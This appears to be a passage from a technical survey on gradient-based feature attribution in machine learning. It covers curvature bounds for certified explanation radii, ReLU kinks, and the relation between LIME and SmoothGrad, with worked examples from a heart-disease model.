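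Moving the zero point of a scale, by contrast, does not change the gradient. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit-recognition networks that give the same outputs, although one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value cancels the units but makes the scores depend on the zero point, and in the same experiment these scores differed between the two networks. This product matters because any method that satisfies three common axioms equals it plus a remainder, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows for sufficiently smooth models.

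Many analysts standardise instead, dividing each feature by its standard deviation, which multiplies its gradient score by the same number. The score then describes a typical difference between people, so it depends on which people the analyst chooses. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg among a hospital's patients and glucose has one of 1 mmol/L, our patient's standardised scores are 0.240 for pressure and 0.144 for glucose. In a diabetes clinic where glucose has a standard deviation of 3 mmol/L, its score would be 0.432 and the ranking would reverse for the same patient and model. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) lists other measures of spread, including a percentage of the interquartile range and the median absolute deviation, and these can produce yet other rankings.

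Scholbeck and colleagues would rather choose a step and run the model on the changed input than use derivatives for this purpose. They argue that computing a derivative doesn't require a step size, but interpreting it does, because people read it as the effect of a one-unit increase. Raising our patient's glucose by 3 mmol/L and running the model again gives an increase in risk of 0.401, whereas the gradient predicts 0.432. The result is exact for that step but doesn't show how the risk changes along the way.

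### What scores for single features leave out

Features can also have effects that belong to no single one of them. For f(x) = x₁x₂,

f(x + h) − f(x) = x₂h₁ + x₁h₂ + h₁h₂.

The gradient predicts the first two terms but omits the third. At (2, 3), raising both features by 1 raises f by 6, but the gradient predicts 5. At the origin, both derivatives are zero, so it predicts no change. The classifier φ(x₁x₂) behaves similarly. At the origin, changing either feature alone leaves the probability at 0.5, so scores of zero satisfy even the strong version of sign faithfulness. But raising both features by 1 increases the probability to 0.731.

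Other scoring methods face the same limitation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that, for the methods it compares, the model must behave linearly for the scores of every set of features to add up to the effect of removing that set. For example, take the product f = x₁x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1, and let removal mean setting a feature to 0. Removing either feature alone lowers f by 1, so each needs a score of 1. Removing both also lowers f by 1, but their scores add up to 2.

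Potyka and colleagues suggest adding scores for pairs of features, taken from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. The approximation becomes

C(x + h) ≈ C(x) + h·g + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ hᵢ hⱼ.

For φ(x₁x₂) at the origin, H₁₂ and H₂₁ are 0.25 and the other entries are zero. If both features rise by 1, the formula predicts an increase of 0.25, close to the true 0.231. If C is twice differentiable, the error now shrinks faster than ‖h‖², and no other combination of single and pairwise scores achieves this.

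The drawback of using second derivatives is the number of scores. A model with k features has k(k + 1)/2 distinct second derivatives, which is 3 for the heart-disease model but 465 for the 30-feature breast-tumour data that Potyka and colleagues used. For images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, the full matrix of second derivatives has about 10¹⁰ entries, according to *SmoothHess* (2023), which proposes a Hessian for a smoothed version of the network.

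With a few hundred features, the matrix is harder to read than to compute. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) timed several methods of scoring pairs on networks with 5, 50 and 500 features. The Hessian scaled well, whereas another method would have needed an estimated 1,000 hours for the largest network. But nobody can take in even 465 numbers. Potyka and colleagues mention scoring only selected pairs, but someone has to select them. Pairwise scores may also miss interactions among three features, since the gradient and Hessian of x₁x₂x₃ are both zero at the origin.

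Second-order scores are probably most useful when the model is uncertain. For networks with piecewise linear logits, *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) proves that adding the Hessian barely changes an explanation of the loss when there are many classes and the predicted class has a probability near 1. On ImageNet, explanations with and without the Hessian could differ considerably when confidence was low.

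### Sensitivity and importance

The most common objection to gradient scores is that they measure the wrong thing. Someone who asks why the heart-disease model gives a patient a risk of 0.993 would expect the answer to mention the high pressure and glucose, yet both gradient scores are close to zero for that patient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an extreme example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the feature is responsible for the whole rise.

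A feature can also have a large gradient score when its value contributes little to the prediction. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a regression experiment in which features with linear effects received gradient scores of about 1, whatever their values. It concludes that gradients are unsuitable for explaining what each feature adds to a particular prediction. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already argued, for an image classifier, that "gradients do not reflect feature importance". *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* (Yasin, Hare and Marcu, 2024) also found that gradients do not necessarily identify the important features.

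Importance is harder to define than sensitivity. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) illustrates the difference with sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the origin. The derivatives are 1 and 0, so the output is more sensitive to x₁. But sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1, so x₂ supposedly contributes the entire output. This second ranking depends on how the function is written. If we rewrite it as (sin(x₁) + 1) + (cos(x₂) − 1), x₁ contributes everything, although the derivatives are unchanged. Defining the contributions therefore requires choosing a reference, which determines how much of the output the features have to account for.

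This supports the reply of Potyka and colleagues, who prefer gradient scores partly because they have a "clearly defined meaning" and involve no random sampling. But that meaning is definite only once we choose which output to differentiate. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can make the logits' gradients almost anything. Definition 4 avoids this problem because it applies to probabilities.

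Potyka and colleagues' experiments cannot settle whether scores should measure sensitivity, even though sensitivity has a definite meaning. The researchers trained logistic regressions on data about diabetes, banknotes and breast tumours, and treated the weights as the true effects of the features. Gradient scores necessarily had a rank correlation of 1 with the weights, because each score is the feature's weight times a positive number shared by all the features. SHAP values had correlations of only 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272, and the researchers concluded that SHAP does not capture the classifier's behaviour at all. But for a linear logit, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the feature's difference from its average, which is positive for some inputs and negative for others, so even exact SHAP values could correlate weakly with the weights. For neural networks, which have no such weights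 to compare with, Potyka and colleagues themselves called it "a philosophical question" whether scores should represent the gradient.

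## How far from the input a gradient can be trusted

A gradient score is faithful in some neighbourhood of the input, but that neighbourhood can be too small to be useful. For example, in the classifier φ(x + 0.01 sin(1000x)), the sine term never moves the logit by more than 0.01, so the output stays within 0.0025 of φ(x), which increases everywhere. But the slope at x = 0.00314 is −2.25. This negative score is faithful only for increases in x of up to about 0.0028, and every increase of more than 0.01 raises the output.

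### A radius from the curvature bound

A guarantee at a definite distance needs a limit on how fast the gradient can change. A number β is a curvature bound for C if, for any two inputs x and y,

‖∇C(x) − ∇C(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖.

Let g be the gradient at x, and move from x to x + h in a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most βt‖h‖, so the linear prediction gathers error at a rate of at most βt‖h‖². Adding this up over the whole path gives

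|C(x + h) − C(x) − h·g| ≤ β‖h‖² ∫₀¹ t dt = β‖h‖²/2.

If only feature i changes, by δ, the gradient predicts a change of δgᵢ. The error is too small to reverse the sign of this change as long as βδ²/2 < |δgᵢ|, which means

|δ| < 2|gᵢ|/β.

For φ(x²), the second derivative is largest at 0, where it equals 0.5, and it never falls below −0.46. So β = 0.5.

| Input | Slope | Guaranteed radius | True radius |
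|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.050 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | −0.246 | 0.98 | 1 |
| −2 | −0.071 | 0.28 | 4 |

Potyka and colleagues noted that the neighbourhood must shrink as the input approaches 0, and the formula shows that it shrinks in proportion to the slope. The formula is almost exact near 0, where the classifier is close to a parabola. At −2 it gives only 7 per cent of the true radius, because β measures the sharpest bend anywhere on the line, which is at 0.

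The radius applies to the change in output from its starting value. The slope is guaranteed to keep its sign only half as far, up to |gᵢ|/β. Starting from −0.5, for example, the slope reaches zero after a step of 0.5.

In the logistic model of heart disease, the second derivative of φ is at most 0.0962 in absolute value, so β for changes in pressure alone is 0.05² × 0.0962 = 0.00024. For the patient with a pressure of 140 and a glucose of 6, the sign of the pressure score is therefore right for any change of less than 100 mmHg. The size of the score is reliable over a much shorter distance. The error in the predicted probability stays below 0.01 for changes of less than √(2 × 0.01/β), or 9.1 mmHg.

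These figures use a β for pressure alone. For this model, a single β that covers changes in every direction is 0.035. Almost all of that is due to glucose, whose weight per mmol/L is twelve times larger. With that β, the guaranteed radius for pressure falls from 100 mmHg to 0.7 mmHg, which is still correct but too small to be useful. Anyone who reports a radius should therefore bound each feature separately, or at least standardise the features first. If the features are standardised using standard deviations of 20 mmHg and 1 mmol/L, a single β gives a radius of 73 mmHg for pressure.

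### What a reader can infer from a gradient

Someone who receives only a gradient doesn't know β. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, revised November 2026) examines what such a reader can conclude. Of the functions the reader considers possible, the model's output at x rules out every one with a different output there, and the explanation may rule out more. The functions that remain can produce only certain lists of outputs on n randomly drawn inputs. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the draw, it rules out some list that the output at x alone allowed.

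Their example of a faithful but useless explanation, one that only repeats the output C(x), rules out nothing more.

An explanation can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree's output is constant except at its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at x rules out trees with a cut exactly through x. But moving such a cut very slightly gives a tree with the same outputs on the sample and a zero gradient at x, so the explanation doesn't rule out any list of outputs on the sample.

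How much a gradient tells the reader also depends on what the reader already knows. If the reader knows that the model is linear, its output and gradient at one input determine it completely. If the reader also knows that the slope is 1 in every feature, the gradient adds no information.

Theorem 5.2 of Günther and colleagues covers inputs from a closed and bounded region in which every part has some probability. Gradients are uninformative over

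- all differentiable functions,
- all continuously differentiable functions whose gradients are shorter than some fixed α, and
- all polynomials.

They become informative if the functions also share a curvature bound β, or if the polynomials have bounded degree and coefficients.

Without a curvature bound, the gradient at x does not rule out any list of outputs on the n sampled inputs. If a function has the right output at x but the wrong gradient, we can correct the gradient without changing the outputs on the sample. With probability 1, none of the sampled inputs is x itself, so some small ball around x contains none of them. Inside the ball, we can replace the function with one that has the right output and the reported gradient at x, and join the two smoothly. A curvature bound prevents this replacement, because a gradient that differs at x must also change the outputs nearby, and a random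 sample has some chance of including a nearby input.

For functions with bounded gradients, the replacement must not be too steep. The published proof has a gap here, because it adds a small sine wave that can break the bound. Suppose the gradient bound is α = 1, the function's slope at x is −0.9, and the reported slope is 0.9. The sine wave must add 1.8 to the slope at x, but half a wave later it subtracts 1.8, which gives a slope of −2.7. The theorem still holds, because the proof can instead use a wave with short, steep rises and long, gentle falls. The falls can lower a slope of −0.9 by slightly less than 0.1 without breaking the bound.

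Collecting gradients at any finite number of inputs does not avoid this negative result, because each explained input needs only its own small ball. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods, including SHAP and rules that hold for most but not all of a region.

Theorem 5.2 limits what a reader can infer from the one score that satisfies Definition 4, which the previous section showed to be unique. From that score alone, a reader cannot draw any certain conclusion about any finite set of other inputs without also knowing how fast the score can change. The theorem does not refute the uniqueness result or show that gradients are unfaithful, because the gradient agrees with the model near x regardless of what a reader can infer.

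The theorem's standard is also demanding, because it counts a list of outputs as possible even if the function that produces it is contrived. Someone who thinks that trained classifiers rarely fluctuate at very small scales could reasonably treat a gradient as evidence. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work, but they cite findings that image classifiers trained without constraints often have noisy gradients, so it isn't safe to assume that a classifier is smooth.

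Their own remedy is to report the gradient along with a radius r and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within r. This makes the explanation informative even over all functions with bounded gradients. For our patient, the explanation could give a pressure score of 0.0120 per mmHg that changes by at most 0.00024 for each mmHg. A reader could then work out that raising the pressure by 10 mmHg adds between 0.108 and 0.132 to the risk. The true increase is 0.124.

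Informativeness cannot replace faithfulness, although Günther and colleagues call it stronger than the classical idea of faithfulness. A method that reports the gradient with every sign reversed gives every nonzero score the wrong sign, but it is exactly as informative as the gradient. It rules out the same functions, because two functions have the same reversed gradient only if they have the same gradient.

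### Curvature bounds for trained networks

Whether this remedy is practical depends on whether anyone can find β for a trained network. The smallest valid β is hard to compute, but any larger number is also valid and merely gives a smaller radius. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, build such a number one layer at a time. Suppose a network applies g and then f. Write L for the largest slope of each part and β for its curvature bound. Then the combination has the curvature bound

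L_f β_g + β_f L_g².

The steepness of f multiplies the curvature of g, and the square of the steepness of g multiplies the curvature of f. For the heart-disease model, when only pressure changes, g is linear with a slope of 0.05 and f is φ, so the formula gives 0.0962 × 0.05², as before.

The bound on a network's curvature can grow very quickly with depth. If every layer has a slope of at most 2 and a curvature of at most 1, the bound for six layers is 2,016. If the slope limit is 1 instead, the bound is only 6. This is one reason to build networks from layers whose slopes cannot exceed 1. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds on the second and third derivatives of such networks.

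Another option is to penalise the curvature bound during training. Entesari and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and used the same quadratic inequality to certify that no change shorter than 36/255 could alter the predicted class. A fully connected network with six layers kept its accuracy, at 62.1 per cent against 61.9 for ordinary training, and its share of test images both correctly classified and certified rose from 0 to 52.1 per cent. For a convolutional network, that share rose from 0 to 49.5 per cent, but accuracy fell from 80.0 to 61.2. A smoother model may therefore be easier to explain but worse at its job. (These certificates concern the predicted class. A certificate for the sign of a score would need the radius formula above.)

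One can also tighten the bound without retraining. Deriving the radius only requires comparing the gradient at x with other gradients, so β only has to cover pairs of inputs that include x. Entesari and colleagues call the resulting β an anchored constant, and it was much smaller than the global constant on networks trained to recognise digits. For φ(x²) at −2, anchoring reduces β from 0.5 to 0.39 and increases the radius from 0.28 to 0.36.

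That is still far from the true radius of 4, because β counts every change in the slope, including those that make it more negative and so cannot reverse its sign. Bounding the derivative directly avoids this. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes how to do so with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the gradient calculation with a range certain to contain it. If the final range for a feature's derivative excludes zero, the sign of its score is right throughout the chosen box of inputs.

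The derivative of φ(x²) is 2x times φ′(x²). At any point less than 2 away from the input −2, 2x is negative and φ′(x²) is positive, so the derivative is certain to be negative. Its size is bounded only loosely. Between −4 and 0, multiplying the ranges of the two factors gives a slope between −2 and 0, although the slope never goes below −0.40. In a deep network this excess width accumulates from layer to layer, and the computed range may include zero even when the derivative is never zero.

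Second derivatives can help where the gradient is small. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) bounds how fast the Hessian can change, which limits the error of the second-order approximation to a multiple of ‖h‖³. For the patient with a pressure of 200, a glucose of 10 and a risk of 0.993, the gradient and β alone guarantee the sign of the pressure score for changes of up to 2.8 mmHg. Adding the second derivative at the input and a bound on the third extends this guarantee to 9.8 mmHg. The sign is actually right at every distance, because the model is monotonic.

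Entesari and Fazlyab tested their bounds on a network that steers a simulated drone, with six inputs and about 1,400 parameters. They bounded its output over a box of inputs by splitting the box into smaller boxes until the bound was tight enough. With a tolerance of 0.01, second-order bounds required 120,000 boxes and 109 seconds, compared with 908,000 boxes and 320 seconds for first-order bounds. With a tolerance of 0.001, second-order bounds still required far fewer boxes but saved little time, taking 531 seconds compared with 555 for first-order bounds.

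Certified bounds of this kind look practical for the small networks that a bank or hospital might train on a few dozen features, but much less practical for large image models. There is some theory for bigger networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that the gradient of a convolutional network with random weights probably changes little within a ball around the input. But training changes the weights, so this result doesn't guarantee the same for a particular trained network.

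### Kinks in ReLU networks

Many networks have no finite β because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Strictly speaking, such a network is not a differentiable classifier. Its logits are linear within each of many regions, and their gradients can jump at the boundaries between regions, called kinks.

Inside a region, the gradient is better than a curvature bound could promise, because it predicts changes in the logits without any error. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show how to calculate the distance to the nearest kink. If zⱼ is the input to the j-th ReLU, the distance is the smallest value of

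|zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖

over all the ReLUs in the network.

At the input (0.2, 0.5), the logit x₁ − 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has gradient (1, 0). The ReLU's input is −0.3 there, with a gradient of length √2, so the nearest kink is 0.21 away and the logit's gradient is constant up to that distance. If only x₁ increases, it reaches the kink after 0.3, and the logit's slope changes from 1 to −2. The logit then falls and returns to its starting value when x₁ has risen by 0.45. The positive score for x₁ therefore has the same sign as the total change in the logit for any increase below 0.45, which is more than twice the distance to the nearest kink.

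The gap is probably larger in real networks. With thousands of ReLUs, at least one is likely to have a kink close to the input, but crossing it may barely change the gradient. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also propose training networks to keep kinks away from the data. They use a random subset of the features to make this feasible for 299-by-299-pixel photographs.

Reporting the distance also helps make the gradient informative. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative over piecewise linear functions if the reader knows where the pieces are. With a certified distance, the reader knows at least part of the piece that contains the input.

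At a kink there may be no correct sign to report. At (0.5, 0.5) in the example, raising x₁ and lowering x₁ both reduce the logit, just as moving either way from 0 raises φ(x²). The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains that any number from 0 to 1 can serve as the slope of a ReLU at zero. Standard software uses 0, which can produce wrong gradients even where the function is smooth. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). This equals x, so its true gradient is 1 everywhere and is faithful at x = 0, but the software returns an unfaithful value of 0 there.

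Such errors are usually rare, because kinks take up no volume in the space of inputs. But real data are not spread evenly over that space. A feature such as the number of missed payments is exactly 0 for many applicants, and in a layer without constant terms every ReLU has its kink at the point where all the layer's inputs are 0. Computers also store only finitely many numbers, which take up no volume either. Lee, Park and Aiken use this to construct a program that computes a straight line but whose computed slope is wrong at every number the computer can represent. They prove that networks with a separate constant for each neuron avoid the problem, but the proof covers derivatives with respect to the weights, whereas a gradient score uses derivatives with respect to the inputs.

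Smooth substitutes for ReLU restore a finite β. One is the exponential linear unit, which returns z for positive z and, in its usual form, e^z − 1 for negative z. Its slope changes continuously, but its second derivative jumps at 0. Entesari and colleagues' method still applies because it bounds changes in the gradient without using second derivatives. However, a close imitation of ReLU has to bend almost as sharply. The function log(1 + e^(kz))/k approaches ReLU as k grows, but its curvature bound is k/4, so for a given slope the guaranteed radius shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

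## Scores fitted or averaged over a neighbourhood

One can choose a neighbourhood first and then find the scores that best describe the classifier across it, rather than taking the gradient at one input and checking how far from that input it holds. LIME fits a linear function to the classifier's outputs in the neighbourhood, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients there. The two methods were developed for different purposes, but under suitable conditions they give the same scores.

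### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way to explain any classifier from its outputs alone. They wanted explanations to have "local fidelity", meaning that they match the model's behaviour near the input. LIME makes many perturbed copies z of the input x, runs the classifier f on each, and gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from x:

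π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

It then finds the linear function g with the smallest weighted error,

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²,

and reports the coefficients of g as scores. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues let only K coefficients differ from zero. With 5,000 perturbed copies, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about 10 minutes for an image network. They warned that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring g's error on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user.

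For text and images, LIME deletes words or greys out patches. For numerical features, the standard software divides each feature's range into bins, by default the quartiles of the training data. For each perturbed copy, it records only whether each feature is in the same bin as in the original input, and it fits the line to these yes-or-no values. A coefficient therefore describes the effect of being in the patient's quartile rather than outside it, not the effect of an increase in the feature. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses a close variant of this method.

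Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when f is linear, each coefficient approaches the feature's weight times a factor. This factor amounts to the feature's average value inside the input's bin minus its average value outside. It differs between features and can be negative, so the coefficients are not generally proportional to the gradient, although the paper concludes that they are. Suppose that blood pressure in the training data is normally distributed with a mean of 130 mmHg and a standard deviation of 20, and that a patient's pressure is 110, which is in the lowest quartile. The average is 104.6 in that quartile and 138.5 outside it. If all the perturbed copies have equal weight, the coefficient for the logit of the heart-disease model is 0.05 × (−33.9) = −1.7, although raising the pressure would raise the logit. The coefficient is closer to a contribution score than to a sensitivity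 score.

The factor can also be zero. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a particular input, Garreau and von Luxburg obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 with a weighting function of width 1. At a width of 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation. Their second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), shows that the default software can also produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into regions, as decision trees do.

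### SmoothGrad

When researchers display the gradient of an image classifier as a picture, it usually looks noisy, with high values at scattered pixels. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over very short distances. They changed a photograph so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the network still classified it correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel changed considerably. They therefore proposed averaging the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise:

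SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + ξⱼ), where each ξⱼ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

A σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best pictures, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. This is evidence that SmoothGrad's maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the noisy plain gradient maps might be "faithful descriptions of what the network is doing". Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still says it is uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the method.

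Potyka and colleagues argue against smoothing. They say that if a model's behaviour changes abruptly between nearby inputs, a faithful explanation should change too, and that we should ask for stable scores only when the model is stable.

### Why the fitted line has the averaged gradient as its slope

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) removed LIME's bins, distance weights and limit on the number of features. Their version, C-LIME, draws perturbed inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred on x and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. They proved that with enough samples it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad.

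With one feature, the proof takes two steps. Let ξ be Gaussian noise with mean 0, variance σ² and density p. Least squares chooses a and b to minimise

E[(f(x + ξ) − a − bξ)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero, and using E[ξ] = 0 and E[ξ²] = σ², gives

b = E[ξ f(x + ξ)]/σ².

The Gaussian density has the special property that p′(ξ) = −ξp(ξ)/σ². Integrating by parts therefore gives

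E[f′(x + ξ)] = −∫ f(x + ξ) p′(ξ) dξ = E[ξ f(x + ξ)]/σ²,

which is b. This second step is known as Stein's lemma. With several features, both methods give Σ⁻¹cov(z, f(z)), where z is a random input drawn from the Gaussian and Σ is its covariance matrix. The features may be correlated, as long as Σ has an inverse.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but integration by parts fails if f jumps. For example, if f is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, its gradient is 0 wherever it exists, so SmoothGrad gives a score of 0, but the line fitted at x = 0 has a slope of 0.40/σ. The theorem holds for differentiable classifiers with bounded gradients, and for ReLU networks, which have kinks but no jumps.

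They also show that averaging stabilises the scores. If the gradient of f is never longer than G, the averaged gradient changes by at most a constant times G/σ per unit of distance. This bounds the curvature of the averaged function even if f is a ReLU network. They give the constant as 1/2, but their proof drops a factor of 2, and the correct constant is √(2/π), or about 0.80. A counterexample to their value is f(x) = |x|, whose gradient never exceeds 1 in size but whose averaged gradient rises at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0.

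In experiments with small networks, including one that predicted the bankruptcy of Polish companies, 100 samples were enough for SmoothGrad and C-LIME to agree closely. SmoothGrad's scores stabilised with fewer samples than C-LIME's.

### A score for each size of change

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), whose logistic transform appeared in the previous section, shows how much averaging can change a score. Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Averaging under Gaussian noise gives

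1 + 10 e^(−(1000σ)²/2) cos(1000x).

With σ = 0.01 the exponential is e^(−50), so the averaged gradient is 1 at every input, to twenty decimal places.

At x = 0.00314, where the gradient is −9, the two scores make very different predictions:

| Increase in x | Change in f | Predicted by gradient | Predicted by averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.0009 | −0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | −0.0074 | −0.0090 | 0.0010 |
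| 0.01 | 0.0154 | −0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1051 | −0.9000 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.9917 | −9.0000 | 1.0000 |

The gradient is more accurate for changes smaller than about 0.0019, and the averaged gradient is more accurate for all larger ones. Only the gradient is faithful by Definition 4, and the averaged gradient even has the wrong sign here. But if x is blood pressure in units of 100 mmHg, the gradient is more accurate only for changes below about 0.19 mmHg, and clinics record pressure in steps of at least 1 mmHg. The averaged gradient of 1 would therefore be more useful to a doctor, while an engineer checking whether tiny measurement errors could disturb the model would need the gradient of −9.

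The averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of a blurred function, E[f(x + ξ)], because averaging the gradients of f gives the same result as averaging f and then taking the gradient. In this example the blurred function is x. Its outputs never differ from those of f by more than 0.01, but its slope can differ by 10. SmoothGrad therefore gives a faithful account of the blurred function rather than the model itself.

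A SmoothGrad score depends heavily on σ. At x = 0.00314, increasing σ from 0 to 0.01 moves the score from −9 to 1, and at σ = 0.00215 the score is zero. The score is therefore hard to interpret without its σ. Reporting the typical error of the fitted line would also help. For σ = 0.01, that error is 0.007, compared with 0.100 for a line with the gradient's slope.

With σ = 0.01 and 50 samples, SmoothGrad's estimate of the slope has a standard error of about 1.0, as large as the slope itself. The least-squares estimate has a standard error of only about 0.1, because the outputs stay close to the line while the gradients vary widely. Agarwal and colleagues found the reverse for their networks, so neither method always needs fewer samples.

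### Explanations as approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this reasoning to eight methods. In its framework, an explanation is a simple function g that approximates f near x. One chooses a family of simple functions, a distribution of inputs around x, and a loss that is zero only when g matches f throughout the neighbourhood. The explanation is the function in that family with the smallest average loss over the distribution.

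All eight methods use linear functions, and they differ in the neighbourhood and the loss. Some compare the outputs of f and g, while others compare their gradients. If g has coefficients w, its gradient is w everywhere, so the second kind of loss is the average of ‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖². The best w is the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad. As σ shrinks to zero, it becomes the gradient at x. (Matching gradients leaves the constant term of g undetermined, but the constant does not affect the scores.)

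| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, as σ → 0 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | x times a number close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | x with random features set to 0, weighted by distance | Outputs |
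| KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression | x with random features set to 0, with Shapley's weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to 0 | Outputs |

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the three methods that add noise return the weights, while the other five return wᵢxᵢ. Han and colleagues argue that a method should recover the model whenever the model is simple enough to serve as an explanation, so they recommend methods that add noise for continuous inputs. But wᵢxᵢ is what a feature contributes relative to a reference input of zero. Their criterion therefore favours sensitivity scores over contribution scores without showing that the contributions are wrong.

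Their "no free lunch" theorem applies to any explanation g* that fits well in one neighbourhood of x, with a loss of at most ε throughout. It guarantees that x has another neighbourhood in which the largest loss of g* is at least d, the smallest worst-case loss that any function in the family can achieve over the whole input space.

The proof uses the input x′ at which g* has its largest loss over the whole space. That loss is at least d, because no function in the family has a worst-case loss below d. The second neighbourhood is the straight line from x to x′. It contains x′, so g*'s largest loss there is also at least d.

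The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows only that a linear explanation cannot match a nonlinear model everywhere. The proof never uses ε, so the result applies equally to explanations that fit badly everywhere. The second neighbourhood may cover the entire input space, and the average loss in it may be small even if the maximum loss is not.

The size of d also depends on the loss. For x + 0.01 sin(1000x), d is 0.0001 if the loss is the squared error in the output, because the line g(x) = x is never wrong by more than 0.01. If the loss is the squared error in the slope, d is 100, because the slope ranges from −9 to 11 and every score is at least 10 away from one of those extremes. With σ = 0.01, minimising either loss gives a score of 1, which is nearly perfect by the first loss and very poor by the second.

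Han and colleagues showed experimentally that the choice of neighbourhood matters. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and explained its predictions for 100 inputs with seven of the methods. They then altered the features with the lowest scores, which should hardly affect the prediction if a method has ranked the features well. When they set these features to zero, the methods that scale features or set them to zero did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. As in the masking tests on text, methods did best when the test used their own kind of perturbation.

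### Accurate surrogates that misreport the model

If an explanation is an approximation, its accuracy seems a natural measure of its faithfulness. One can call the surrogate g faithful to the extent that it predicts the model's outputs on inputs near x. This measure works for models without gradients and allows degrees of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

Potyka and colleagues object that a surrogate can be accurate for the wrong reasons. They imagine a credit model that has learned to give everyone in one ethnic group a low score. Most members of the group have low incomes, so a surrogate that uses income and ignores ethnicity may predict the model's scores well, and anyone reading its coefficients will conclude that the model is unbiased.

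A surrogate can fit a model's scores closely while relying on a feature the model doesn't use. In an invented example, u is an applicant's income and v is the share of people in the applicant's area who are not members of the group. Both are standardised to have variance 1, their correlation is 0.95, and the model's score is v. The surrogate 0.95u accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the model's scores. Sign faithfulness rules out the surrogate's positive score for income, because raising u alone leaves the model's output unchanged. The strong version also rules out its score of zero for v.

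This error arises when the surrogate omits v, for example because the number of features is limited or because of a decision not to show a protected characteristic. Correlation between the features is not enough to produce it. If the samples are Gaussian and the regression includes both features, the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues applies despite the correlation, and least squares gives the correct scores of 0 for income and 1 for area.

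A penalty on large coefficients can cause a milder version. Garreau and von Luxburg note that LIME uses ridge regression by default, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues derive a formula for C-LIME with this penalty. In the credit example, a penalty of 0.1 gives income a score of 0.31 and area a score of only 0.64.

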